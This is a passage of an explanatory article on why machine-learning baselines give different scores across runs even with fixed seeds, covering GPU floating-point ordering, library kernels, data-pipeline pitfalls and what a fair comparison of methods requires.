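# Non-deterministic baseline code and fair comparison in machine learning

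## What is a non-deterministic baseline?

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with the one they propose. They usually download and run the baseline's reference implementation, the code its developers published, instead of writing their own. The baseline is non-deterministic if this code can give different scores when run repeatedly with the same data and settings. The new method's measured gain then depends partly on which baseline run the researchers report.

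Training the same baseline twice can give different accuracies, even with the same seed, the number that should make its random choices repeat. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10, a network that classifies images, 16 times on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. They kept the data, settings, library versions and graphics processor (GPU) the same and fixed every seed, but accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. They point to a published paper that had reported an improvement of 0.8 percentage points over this baseline. The improvement may be real, but one run of each method cannot establish it, because two runs of the baseline alone can differ by more than that.

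The discrepancy between runs is often trivial. *How to confugure pytorch to get deterministic results?*, a forum post about PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, reports running an example program twice with seed 0 and getting 9,848 and then 9,847 correct answers out of 10,000. A gain that small would not be worth publishing. The discrepancy becomes a problem when it is about as large as the gain, and a researcher who runs the baseline only once can't tell whether it is.

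### Training runs, seeds and tuning

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run begins with random weights and feeds the network examples in small batches. After each batch, it changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of error. When the run ends, the researcher scores the network on test examples that were not used in training.

Several steps are random on purpose, because randomness tends to produce better networks. The program draws the initial weights at random, shuffles the examples, alters them randomly (by flipping or cropping images, for instance), and may use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. These random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but is determined entirely by a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, the generator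 produces the same sequence in every run.

In some programs, fixing the seed is enough to make runs repeatable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a training framework with separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the image alterations. Changing only the data-order seed gives the network the same altered images in a different order. Keeping all three fixed produces the same network on every run. However, PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018) does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds. A program may also use several random number generators, such as Python's, NumPy's and PyTorch's, and seeding one does not seed the others.

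Researchers usually tune hyperparameters before they compare methods. These are settings that are not learned in training, such as the learning rate (the size of each weight change), the batch size and the amount of dropout. Researchers try several values, score each on a validation set kept apart from the test set, and keep the best. Each trial is itself a training run, so noise affects both the choice of settings and the later comparison of methods. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) begins with both situations: a model slightly better than the "current best", and a set of hyperparameter values with only minor differences between them. In both cases, researchers cannot tell from a single score whether the difference is real.

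### Algorithmic and implementation noise

Run-to-run noise is the spread of scores across repeated runs of the same code and settings, written as a standard deviation σ. A value of σ means little unless readers know whether the seed was fixed or varied, since the two procedures measure different things.

In 2020, Pham and colleagues divided the causes of this noise into algorithmic and implementation-level factors. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues used the same division two years later in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*. Algorithmic noise comes from intended randomness, such as initial weights, data order and dropout, and a seed can fix it. Implementation noise comes from software and hardware, chiefly because computers round their sums and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Seeds don't control this second kind. Summers and Dinneen note, for example, that the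 noise from cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, can be turned on or off but not seeded. To separate the two kinds, Zhuang and colleagues trained networks under four conditions: with both kinds of noise, with deterministic software but varying seeds, with a fixed seed but ordinary software, and, as a control, with neither kind of noise.

If the seed is fixed and there is no implementation noise, the code has bitwise determinism, meaning that repeated runs in the same environment give identical bits. A single non-deterministic operation can break this. The 2024 paper *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* reports an experiment on a small network whose only non-deterministic operation was a routine that adds values into an array. One user trained the network 1,000 times on one machine and got 1,000 different sets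 of weights.

The two kinds of noise can be hard to tell apart in practice. Okoe-Mensah (2026), in *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap*, ran a simple text classifier seven times on each of three medical topics with the same command, data and data-splitting seeds, and the scores still varied. He suspected a library of processor routines and disabled it for two of the seven runs on one topic, but their results fell within the range of the other five. He now suspects the random initial weights, which the program's seeding apparently does not fully control. If he is right, this is algorithmic noise by the definitions above, because a seed could fix it, but someone who has only downloaded the code cannot distinguish it from implementation noise until somebody finds the missing seed.

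Published baselines have had the same defect. Li and Talwalkar (2019) surveyed 12 papers from leading conferences on neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design. None of the papers that released code also released the seeds. DARTS is one of the best-known methods, and its code for CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, was not deterministic even with a fixed seed.

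### Three meanings of reproducibility

A researcher who says that a baseline "reproduces" may mean that a second run gives identical bits, that repeated runs with fresh seeds or a fresh implementation give the same distribution of scores, or that the experiment leads again to the same conclusion about which method is better. Papers use different terms, which match these three meanings only roughly. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) distinguishes methods, results and inferential reproducibility, while *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) distinguishes technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats "reproducible" as incomplete until the writer names the level of reproducibility and the test that goes with it, which seems right whichever terms are used.

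A training run can be exactly repeatable without its score being typical. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) trained a language model of 163 million parameters, then trained it again more than a month later on a different machine with the same seed. The weights were bit-for-bit identical, and the test loss was 3.691526 both times. Two further runs with other seeds had losses that were lower (better) by 0.018 and 0.038. Earlier in the project, one change to the training procedure had been credited with an improvement of 0.014. Changing only the seed therefore improved the score more than the supposed improvement had, and repeating the original seed could not have revealed this.

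Li and Talwalkar saw the same thing with their own method, a form of random search. Repeating the run with the same seeds gave exactly the same perplexity on a language-modelling benchmark, 55.5 (lower is better), but new seeds gave 56.5. Their rerun of DARTS had reached 55.9, so random search beat DARTS only with the first set of seeds.

Runs whose scores come from the same distribution can still lead to different conclusions. Okoe-Mensah tested whether a classifier that helps medical reviewers find relevant articles works better with subject headings chosen by human experts than with headings assigned by simple text matching. He measured the share of reading that the classifier saves. For two of his three topics, opioids and ADHD, the set-up stayed the same across all seven reruns, so each topic's scores come from one distribution. On articles about opioids, the expert headings had an average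 advantage of 0.007, but the advantage in individual runs ranged from −0.019 to +0.038. On articles about ADHD, it ranged from −0.035 to +0.043, and four of the seven runs favoured the expert headings. A single run per topic could therefore have favoured either kind of heading. Bouthillier and colleagues found the same problem with image classifiers. When they ranked eight network designs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the order varied greatly from one random initialisation to the next. The ranking was steadier on CIFAR-100, but it took repeated runs to show this.

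A conclusion can also hold when the exact numbers change between runs. On the third topic, statins, Okoe-Mensah got a different number in each of seven runs, two of which had the processor routines disabled. The results ranged from +0.077 to +0.114, but all seven favoured the expert headings. When he split the data into ten parts instead of five, so that each training run had more articles to learn from, the average advantage fell from 0.096 to 0.021. A result that is stable across reruns may therefore still depend partly on the experiment's design.

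Bit-for-bit repetition is useful for debugging, because a programmer hunting for a fault needs it to recur, and for auditing, because an auditor may need to replay a run exactly. The blog essay *On the Reproducibility of ML experiments* undervalues these uses when it calls bit-for-bit repetition of someone else's run meaningless. But it is mostly right about scientific claims, where it argues that the time is better spent checking whether others reach the same conclusion. *Inference for Reasoning Models* likewise reserves exact replay for purposes such as debugging and auditing, and assigns research claims to the statistical level. Treating an exact replay as support for a research claim is risky because, as Bouthillier and colleagues warn, fixing a seed can inadvertently limit a conclusion to that seed.

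### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison is fair when both methods have a similar chance to do well. This requires the same data, environment, tuning effort, number of runs and scoring method.

Using the same data means using the same training, validation and test splits as well as the same files. The environment includes the hardware, the library versions and the surrounding training code. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that deterministic settings work only within one GPU architecture, and that networks trained on different GPU architectures can have similar accuracy but very different predictions. The training code can matter more than the hardware or the library versions. Li and Talwalkar ran the original code for ENAS, another architecture-search method, but could not match its published perplexity of 56.3. The final ENAS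 design had a perplexity of 58.6 when retrained with the DARTS code. Their own random search reached 55.5, which beats ENAS by 0.8 using the published figure or by 3.1 using the retrained one.

Because a learning rate that suits one network may cripple another, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving each method a comparable opportunity to perform well, rather than identical settings. If one method gets a large tuning budget and the other only its default settings, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as the quality of the method. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, advises giving the baseline the same attention as the new method. A comparison can mislead even when the budgets are nominally equal. In the one that *Winning by Peeking* (2026) re-examines, three automatic tuning systems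 received the same time limit. Two treated it as a hard stop, but the paper's own system used it only to decide whether to continue its loop, so it could run past the limit.

No single number of runs suits every case. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran each of 186 experiments 100 times with varied seeds and argue that a model's performance is a distribution, not a single value. They say most studies of this kind use only three to ten runs. A researcher who runs her own method five times and the baseline once knows much less about the baseline, and the five-run average may make the difference between the two look more reliable than it is.

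### Variance and bias

Noise can make a comparison less certain without making it unfair. Write μ_N and μ_B for the average scores that the new method and the baseline would reach over endlessly many runs. One run of each gives the difference

D = (μ_N − μ_B) + (e_N − e_B),

where e_N and e_B are the noise in the two runs, each zero on average. The average of D is therefore the true difference. This is variance: the measured gain may be too high or too low, and noise alone favours neither method. If the two runs are independent and both methods have the same σ, D has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With n runs of each method averaged, this falls to σ × √(2/n).

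The WideResNet runs allow a rough estimate of the noise in a comparison. The highest and lowest of 16 draws from a normal distribution typically lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so a range of 2.9 points suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. Two runs of the unchanged baseline would then differ by 0.8 points or more about half the time. Averaging ten runs of each method would cut the standard deviation of the difference from about 1.2 points to below 0.4. The estimate is pessimistic, because 2.9 points is the widest fixed-seed spread that Pham and colleagues found. It also assumes that scores are normally distributed, and Coakley and Gundersen found that they often aren't.

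Bias shifts the result in one direction, and more runs do not remove it. If a researcher tunes her own method carefully and leaves the baseline at its defaults, a thousand runs of each will precisely measure the wrong difference. *Winning by Peeking* reports extreme statistical significance under its flawed protocol, as one would expect from a consistent bias. But the size of a bias is hard to guess in advance. Bouthillier and colleagues deliberately applied settings chosen for one family of networks to all the others, and the newer members of the favoured family still did not stand out.

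Random variation between runs biases a comparison when researchers choose which runs to report by their scores. If a researcher compares the best of five runs of her own method with a single run of the baseline, both scores are genuine, but the difference overstates her method's advantage on average.

The distinction also helps when a reference implementation scores below the results in its paper. In the GitHub thread *On the issue of code reproduction*, a user reports accuracies 0.2 to 0.7 points below the published ones on all models. Someone replies that unstable results on CIFAR-100 may be the cause, and that the paper averaged five runs. But instability would tend to scatter scores on both sides of the published figures, so a shortfall on every model looks more like a difference in set-up. The user mentions running on one GPU, which would be a sensible first thing to check.

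## Why does the same seed give different results on a GPU?

Pham and colleagues fixed every seed, but their WideResNet runs still gave different results because a seed does not control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. In computer arithmetic, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

### Why the order of addition matters

The standard 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits of a number, or about seven decimal digits, and a separate exponent for its scale. The gap between neighbouring representable numbers therefore grows with their size. Around 100,000,000 the gap is 8, so a computer has to round 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The same three numbers can then give two different totals:

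(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. Adding two numbers gives the same result in either order, so the discrepancy can arise only with three or more.

In most sums, the order of addition affects only the last digits. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* reports that shuffling a list of a million 64-bit numbers changed their sum by around 10⁻¹². The effect also occurs on CPUs. In another test from the same paper, several threads added the same numbers ten times and produced five different totals, which agreed to 15 digits. When the threads had to add in a fixed order, all ten totals were identical.

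### Atomic addition in a backward pass

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. Each thread runs the same short program, called a kernel, on its own piece of the data. Training uses kernels in the forward pass, which computes the network's predictions and the loss, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each weight).

In the forward pass, a thread typically reads many values and writes one result to a memory cell of its own. The backward pass reverses this flow: if many results depended on one value, each of them contributes to that value's gradient. A language model, for example, has an embedding table, with a row of numbers for every word or word fragment. If "the" occurs 300 times in a batch, 300 contributions go to the gradient of the same row. For each cell in that row, a simple kernel adds them up as follows:

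1. Each thread computes one contribution. With the same weights and data, each contribution has the same value in every run.
2. Each thread sends its contribution to the shared cell as an atomic addition. The hardware reads the cell, adds the contribution and writes the new total in one indivisible step, so no thread can overwrite another's work.
3. The hardware performs the additions in the order in which they arrive. That order depends on when the scheduler started each group of threads and how long each thread waited for data from memory, and both can vary between runs.
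4. The hardware rounds the total after every addition, so a different order of arrival can leave a slightly different gradient in the cell.

If three threads add 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 to a cell that holds 0, two of the six possible orders give 1 and the other four give 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. In an example from NVIDIA's 2019 slides, *determinism in deep learning*, a cell holds 1, one group of threads adds 5 and another adds 4. The value in between is 6 or 5, depending on which group comes first, but the total is always 10 because small whole numbers need no rounding. Gradients are rarely small whole numbers, so the order of addition can change their total.

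Someone in the forum thread *Reproducibility of CUDAExtension* compares atomic addition with an ordinary loop that adds each value to the cell its key points to. The loop performs the same additions in a fixed order.

Only cells that receive several contributions are affected. *F.grid_sample non-deterministic backward results* describes an example in an operation that builds a new image by reading an old one at chosen points. The gradient of the old image changed between runs because several new pixels may read the same old pixel, so their contributions are added in one cell. The gradient of the reading points did not change, since each point belongs to a single new pixel. The variation occurred even with cuDNN turned off because PyTorch's own version of the operation also uses atomic addition.

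Programmers use atomic addition because it is simple and often fast. The alternative is to add in a fixed pattern, such as the tree NVIDIA describes in a post on its core GPU libraries: each thread adds its own elements, small groups of threads combine their totals, larger blocks combine those, and a second kernel adds up the blocks. For a plain sum, this takes little or no extra time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* found the best fixed-order method less than 0.2% slower than the atomic one on an older NVIDIA GPU, the V100, and about 4.5% slower on the newer GH200. On an AMD GPU, a fixed-order method was the fastest of all. The slowdown is much larger when the values go to scattered cells. PyTorch's `index_add`, which does this, took 161 microseconds on an H100 with the deterministic kernel and 13 with the atomic one,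 which is the default.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that parallel threads and rounding, which people often blame for GPU variation, are only part of the explanation, since a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same bits each time. The threads may finish in any order, but a kernel can still combine their results in a fixed one. Large training systems can do this too. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the software that trained the language model DeepSeek-V4 gives each of the GPU's processing units its own buffer in the backward pass, then adds the buffers in a fixed order.

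### When the software picks a different kernel

Some variation arises before any thread starts, because the software may choose a different kernel for the same task. This is common with convolution, in which an image network slides small filters over a picture. Several algorithms can perform it, and they add the products in different orders. cuDNN's optional benchmarking feature times several of them for each new input size and uses the fastest for the rest of the run. According to PyTorch's documentation, noise in these timings can change which algorithm is selected from one run to the next, even on the same machine.

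Turning benchmarking off fixes the choice of algorithm, but the chosen algorithm may be non-deterministic. NVIDIA's cuDNN documentation page *Odds and Ends* lists the routines that use atomic additions. They include two algorithms for the gradient of a convolution's filters, one for the gradient of its input, and the backward pass of max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each patch.

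Matrix multiplication usually goes through cuBLAS, another NVIDIA library. Its manual, *CUBLAS Library*, guarantees bit-identical results across runs on the same type of GPU with the same library version, but not when a program uses several streams (queues of GPU work that can run at the same time). The library then chooses workspace, or scratch memory, for each routine as the streams progress, and may use a different implementation of the same multiplication as a result.

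A newer version of the timing problem comes from compilers. PyTorch can compile a network into custom kernels, and its compiler may time several configurations of each kernel, which split the sums into blocks of different sizes. If another job starts on the GPU during the timing, it can slow down one configuration and change which one the compiler chooses. In a blog post on FlexAttention, a compiled form of attention (the operation by which language models relate words to each other), drisspg (2025) tested the effect of this by making the compiler choose configurations at random. Two of the three gradients then differed between runs, because they depend on a small preliminary sum that the third doesn't use. drisspg also retracts earlier advice on making FlexAttention repeatable, which was right for the forward pass but wrong for the backward pass.

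Other people's jobs can affect results more directly on a shared GPU. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with VITAMIN-E* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing one GPU among several programs, using 1,000 trials with matched inputs. Systems that only changed which part of the GPU a kernel ran on produced bit-identical results. Two systems that also reshaped the kernel to fit the free capacity did not, because reshaping changed how it grouped its sums. Sharing a GPU therefore doesn't change results by itself, but a researcher who rents part of one may not know which kind of system the provider runs.

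Training on several GPUs adds another sum, because each GPU computes a gradient from its share of the batch and the system must then add these gradients. If it adds them as they arrive, the order can vary, just as it does with atomic additions. Even with a fixed order, two GPUs group the contributions differently from four. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, a guide to a toolkit for training vision networks, lists the same number of GPUs, the same GPU architecture and the same library versions as requirements for identical results. Rerunning an eight-GPU baseline on a single GPU therefore changes the rounding, even if the total batch size is the same.

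Upgrading a library can also make a repeatable baseline unrepeatable. In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user moved from version 2.8 to 2.12 and found that some models no longer gave the same result twice. The user traced this to a faster kernel for the embedding gradient, which PyTorch's developers had added between those versions. A maintainer replied that the developers don't guarantee any operation will stay deterministic unless the user asks for deterministic algorithms. Code that gave identical results on every run when its authors published it may therefore give results that vary between runs with current libraries.

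### One machine and different types of GPU

Two types of GPU can also give different results from each other, even when each repeats its own results exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a language-model training run that outsiders can audit step by step, therefore treats agreement across hardware as a stronger requirement than determinism on one machine.

The same seed can give different results on different GPUs partly because GPUs vary in the number and size of their processing units, so libraries divide the work differently to keep them all busy. cuBLAS guarantees identical bits only between GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units, and cuDNN does not guarantee them across architectures. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) identifies another cause in tensor cores, the circuits that modern NVIDIA GPUs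 use to multiply matrices. Tensor cores cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, and the number of digits they carry internally changes from one generation to the next. Two GPUs could therefore run the same kernel in the same order and still get different bits. The GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instruction gives the same bits on every architecture.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, training runs on an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti diverged despite using the same software version, seed and deterministic settings.

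Variation in results between GPUs is easy to miss when comparing methods. A researcher who runs a baseline five times on one GPU and gets the same score each time may conclude that it has no implementation noise. Someone with another GPU may get a different score, also the same in all five runs, and neither can tell from their own reruns that the hardware made a difference.

### Which operations are affected

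The documentation for PyTorch's deterministic mode, *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, lists the operations that are normally non-deterministic. In this mode, which a later section discusses as a remedy, some of them switch to a deterministic algorithm. Others have no deterministic alternative, so the program stops with an error. The table shows common examples on NVIDIA GPUs and the kinds of baseline that typically use them.

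| Operation | Typical baselines | In deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Image classifiers, object detectors | Uses an alternative |
| `scatter_add`, `index_add` | Graph networks | Uses an alternative |
| Embedding (backward pass) | Language models, recommender systems | Uses an alternative |
| Bilinear interpolation (backward pass) | Image segmentation | Raises an error |
| Adaptive average pooling (backward pass) | Segmentation with pooling at several scales | Raises an error |
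| `grid_sample` (backward pass) | Optical flow, image registration | Raises an error |
| CTC loss (backward pass) | Speech and handwriting recognition | Raises an error |

Many entries on the full list apply only to the backward pass, as we would expect if colliding gradients are the cause. Segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, usually shrink the image and later enlarge the result by bilinear interpolation. Each enlarged pixel is a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the small image, so in the backward pass each small pixel receives gradients from many enlarged ones. Graph networks, which work on data such as molecules or citations, have collisions in the forward pass too, because each node adds up messages from its neighbours. CTC loss lets a speech recogniser learn from a transcript without knowing when each letter was spoken. It sums over the possible ways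 of lining up the letters with the sound, and its backward pass combines many contributions for each letter.

PyTorch has several implementations of attention, the core of most language models. All are deterministic in the forward pass, but the fast ones are non-deterministic by default in the backward pass, one because it uses atomic additions and another because its kernel may split the work. Fine-tuning a language model can therefore give different results between runs for the same reasons that training an image classifier can.

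The documentation has not always been accurate. PyTorch's general notes on reproducibility, dated May 2026, still use `index_add` as an example of an operation that raises an error, while the list gives it a deterministic alternative. The list is probably right, since the NVIDIA toolkit relies on such an alternative and *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* timed one in 2024. The same paper reports the opposite error. The documentation of the time appeared to include a deterministic `scatter_reduce`, but a program that requested it would not run. The list also omitted the embedding operation until the user with the upgraded PyTorch pointed it out.

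An operation on the list may not vary in practice. The same researchers tried the listed operations with many settings on an H100 and saw differences in only nine of them, with average relative differences of at most about five parts in a million. Large inputs varied more often than small ones because they give threads more chances to run in a different order. A baseline can therefore appear deterministic in a quick test on a small example and still vary at full size.

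The operation responsible can also be hard to identify. In the forum thread *Reproducibility issue*, a user of a graph-network library had set every seed and still saw accuracy change by up to a few thousandths on a GPU, but never on a CPU. The user suspected `scatter_add`. Someone replied that the library doesn't use it and relies on a form of matrix multiplication instead.

### Custom kernels

Researchers often write their own kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, when PyTorch has no suitable operation or only a slow one. PyTorch cannot detect whether such a kernel is deterministic. According to PyTorch's guide for its developers, deterministic mode is only a global flag. The code for each non-deterministic operation must check the flag and, if it is set, either switch to a deterministic version or raise an error. A kernel without this check runs as usual, with no warning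 to the user. The guide says that even some of PyTorch's own operations lacked the check when it was written.

3D Gaussian Splatting is a widely used baseline of this kind. It reconstructs a scene from photographs as many coloured, partly transparent blobs, called Gaussians, and draws them with a custom CUDA program, the rasterizer. To draw a pixel, the rasterizer blends all the Gaussians that overlap it, from front to back. In the backward pass, each pixel contributes to the gradients of every Gaussian it shows. *SprintGS* (Watanabe and Konno, 2026) explains that the original implementation divides this work by pixel, so many threads add to the same Gaussian's gradients with atomic additions. A large Gaussian in the background may collect gradients from thousands of pixels in an order that no PyTorch setting controls.

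The method probably amplifies these differences because it repeatedly removes some Gaussians and copies or splits others during training. One of the criteria is whether a Gaussian's gradient exceeds a threshold. If the gradient is very close to the threshold, a difference in the last digit can decide whether the program creates a new Gaussian, and from then on the two runs have different numbers of parameters. Many newer versions divide the backward pass by Gaussian instead of by pixel, mainly for speed. This reduces the collisions, but a Gaussian that extends over several image tiles still has a separate contribution from each tile, and the program has to add these up.

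Deformable DETR, Grounding DINO and Mask2Former, which are common baselines for finding or outlining objects in images, all use a form of attention with its own CUDA kernel. According to NVIDIA, the kernel's backward pass uses atomic additions and has no deterministic version. NVIDIA's toolkit can replace the kernel with slower code made of standard PyTorch operations, but users have to switch this on separately for each model.

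Users who only download the code have to find such a kernel by elimination. In *Reproducibility of CUDAExtension*, a user could not repeat the training of a published video model despite setting the Python, NumPy and PyTorch seeds. Results were repeatable when the user trained only the last layer or swapped in a standard video network, which left the CUDA extension that came with the model. The user asked whether its seed could be fixed, and another forum member read the code and found an atomic addition.

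### How training amplifies a tiny difference

Differences of a few parts in a million matter because they can grow during training, as a log in the forum thread *Non-deterministic behavior of Pytorch upsample/interpolate* shows. The user twice trained a network containing an interpolation step, with the same seed and the same 67 images in the same order. The losses on the first image were identical to the last printed digit because no backward pass had yet taken place. On the second image, they were 1.4302683 and 1.4302685. By the tenth, they differed in the third decimal place, and on the 66th they were 1.34 and 1.45. When the user replaced the interpolated values with a constant, the two runs matched exactly.

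Summers and Dinneen measured the same process by making one deliberate change. They made training fully deterministic and trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. They then trained it again with everything the same except one weight in the first layer, which they changed by a single bit. This is the smallest change a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| Point in training | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the other | Difference (points) |
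|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 25.74% | 25.56% | 0.18 |
| After 2 epochs | 33.45% | 31.12% | 2.33 |
| After 3 epochs | 41.27% | 30.85% | 10.42 |
| End of training (500 epochs) | 90.12% | 90.0% | 0.12 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images, which here takes about 98 weight updates. Each update depends on the current weights, so a small difference in the weights slightly changes the gradient, which makes the difference a little larger at the next update. A difference of one part in ten million that grew by 6% per update would be as large as the weights themselves in fewer than 300 updates, or about three epochs. The real growth rate is not constant, but the calculation shows that small increases are enough. The effect also depends on having several layers. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a single-layer model, it stayed close to its original path throughout training.

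The gap of 10.42 points appeared while the networks were still learning quickly, and it had almost closed by the end of training. Both networks finished near 90% accuracy, with the altered network ahead by 12 of the 10,000 test images. In a related experiment with the same classifier, the researchers varied only the noise from cuDNN. The resulting networks were about equally accurate, but they had learned different solutions and disagreed with each other on 10.5% of the test images.

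Because a single pair of runs could differ by chance, Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment many times, changing a different weight by one bit each time. The final accuracies varied roughly as much as when they changed all the initial weights, the order of the data or the random image alterations. This explains why rounding can produce as much noise as a new seed. Any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same growth, and its original size soon stops mattering. GPU noise is more than large enough to start this growth. In one test, cuDNN changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%, a relative change about 400 times as large as the one-bit change in the example above.

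Researchers disagree about when networks are most sensitive to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found an early chaotic phase in which even extremely small changes reliably make identical runs diverge, an effect that fades quickly as training continues. Summers and Dinneen did not find the start of training especially sensitive. When they kept everything deterministic for the first 50 epochs and allowed noise only after that, final accuracy varied almost as much as it did with noise throughout. The two findings may be compatible, because Kwok and colleagues mainly compared the networks' weights and internal workings, whereas Summers and Dinneen measured the spread of accuracy and left the noise on until the end of training. The disagreement makes little difference to someone running a baseline, because GPU noise is present from the first backward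 pass.

How much the scores diverge depends on the network and the length of training. The 1,000 small networks trained for *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* had different weights but similar losses after ten epochs. In deeper networks trained for longer, removing most of the non-deterministic operations may not help much, because a single remaining one is enough to start the divergence. The maintainer who answered the question about embeddings similarly asked why anyone would want that one operation to be deterministic if the others were not.

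## What can go wrong in a data pipeline when the seed is set?

In the forum log of the network with an interpolation step, both runs received the same 67 images in the same order, so the GPU alone caused the difference between them. Many training programs don't guarantee identical input, because an image goes through several steps on the CPU before it reaches the GPU, and some of these steps can vary even when the researcher has set a seed.

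### From the disk to the GPU

The same seed can shuffle a dataset into different orders on two machines if the program lists the files in a different order on each. Python's usual functions for listing a folder return the names in whatever order the file system supplies, which need not be alphabetical. This order rarely changes on one computer, but copying the dataset to another disk can change it. A seeded shuffle rearranges files by their position in the list, not by name. If seed 0 puts position 17 first, the first picture may be `cat_017.jpg` on one machine and a different file on another. Sorting the names before shuffling removes the problem. PyTorch's standard class for image folders sorts them, but research code that lists its own files may not.

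Python can also change the order of data between runs on the same machine. It orders the items in a set (an unordered collection) by hash, a number computed from each item. For text, the hash function changes at random each time a program starts. If a program collects the words of its training texts in a set and then numbers them, "cat" may get row 12 of the embedding table in one run and row 4,031 in the next. Seeding Python's random module does not prevent this. The user has to set the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to a fixed number before Python starts. During training, the change in order acts like a new seed, because the same initial weights go to different words. It does more harm if a separate test script rebuilds the numbering, because the trained rows are then matched to the wrong words.

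Next, the program decides whether the photograph is for training or testing. Most people use a scikit-learn function for this, which splits the data at random using NumPy's global generator unless the caller passes a seed. Without a seed, two methods may be tested on different images, and the one with the easier test set looks better. The error is larger if training and testing are separate programs and each makes its own split. If 80% of the data is used for training, about 80% of the images in the second program's test set would have been in the first program's training set, so the score would probably be far too high.

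The program then turns the file into pixels. The JPEG standard allows decoders small differences in rounding, so different libraries, or different versions of one library, can produce slightly different pixel values. Resizing usually makes a bigger difference. When the image library Pillow shrinks a picture, it averages over all the old pixels that fall within each new one. The default method in OpenCV, another image library, uses only the four nearest pixels, which leaves jagged edges that Pillow would smooth. PyTorch's companion library torchvision made this smoothing the default for images held as tensors (arrays of numbers) in version 0.17, so the same line of code can give different pictures before and after an upgrade. Like a change of GPU type, these differences can shift the score without adding run-to-run noise in a fixed environment.

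Reading and decoding are slow, so most programs do them in parallel. In TensorFlow, another neural-network library, the data module tf.data can read several files at once. By default it delivers the examples in a fixed order, so one slow file can hold up the rest. Users can turn off the fixed order for speed, and tf.data then delivers examples as they become ready. It shuffles by keeping, say, 10,000 examples in a buffer and repeatedly picking one at random. The seed fixes which place in the buffer it picks from, but that place can hold a different example if the examples arrived in another order. No seed controls the order of arrival, so this variation is implementation noise, though rounding doesn't cause it.

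PyTorch's data loader has a similar option, `in_order`, which is on by default. According to the `torch.utils.data` documentation, turning it off can harm reproducibility and, if the dataset is imbalanced, may skew the data that the network receives.

### The number of workers

PyTorch's DataLoader can use several worker processes to prepare batches while the GPU trains. People adjust the number of workers for speed, to suit their computer. In the forum thread *Large differences in training runs depending on worker number*, the final results of one user's runs differed by up to about 4% depending on this number.

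Someone replied with a small test in PyTorch 1.0. It shuffled 30 examples into batches of four and drew a random number for each example, using the same seed with two workers and then with four. The order of the examples was identical. The random numbers matched in the first two batches but not in the third, where example 2 got 0.5242 with two workers and 0.6540 with four. With four workers, 0.5242 went to example 13 in the fifth batch. This happened because each worker has its own sequence of random numbers, and the first worker's second batch is the third batch overall with two workers and the fifth with four.

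According to the reply, there is no reason why any particular number of workers should give better results. That seems right as long as every worker has its own seed. In that case, lowering the number of workers to suit a machine with fewer processor cores in effect changes the seed for the augmentations (random alterations of the images). This is ordinary algorithmic noise, but it is easy to overlook because the seed in the configuration file stays the same.

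The number of workers can also introduce a bias. Some datasets arrive as a stream that the program can only read from start to finish. DataLoader gives each worker a full copy of such a dataset, so the data will be duplicated unless the user's code divides it among the workers, according to the PyTorch documentation. With four workers and no such code, the network gets every example four times per epoch. A baseline trained for 100 epochs would then get 400 epochs' worth of training, and rerunning it would not reveal the error because the score would be the same each time.

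### Identical "random" augmentations

The best-known fault in PyTorch data pipelines comes from using NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, in worker processes. On Linux, DataLoader normally starts its workers by forking, which copies the running program and its memory, including the current state of NumPy's global random number generator. Before 2021, DataLoader gave each worker a different seed for PyTorch's own generator but did not reseed NumPy's.

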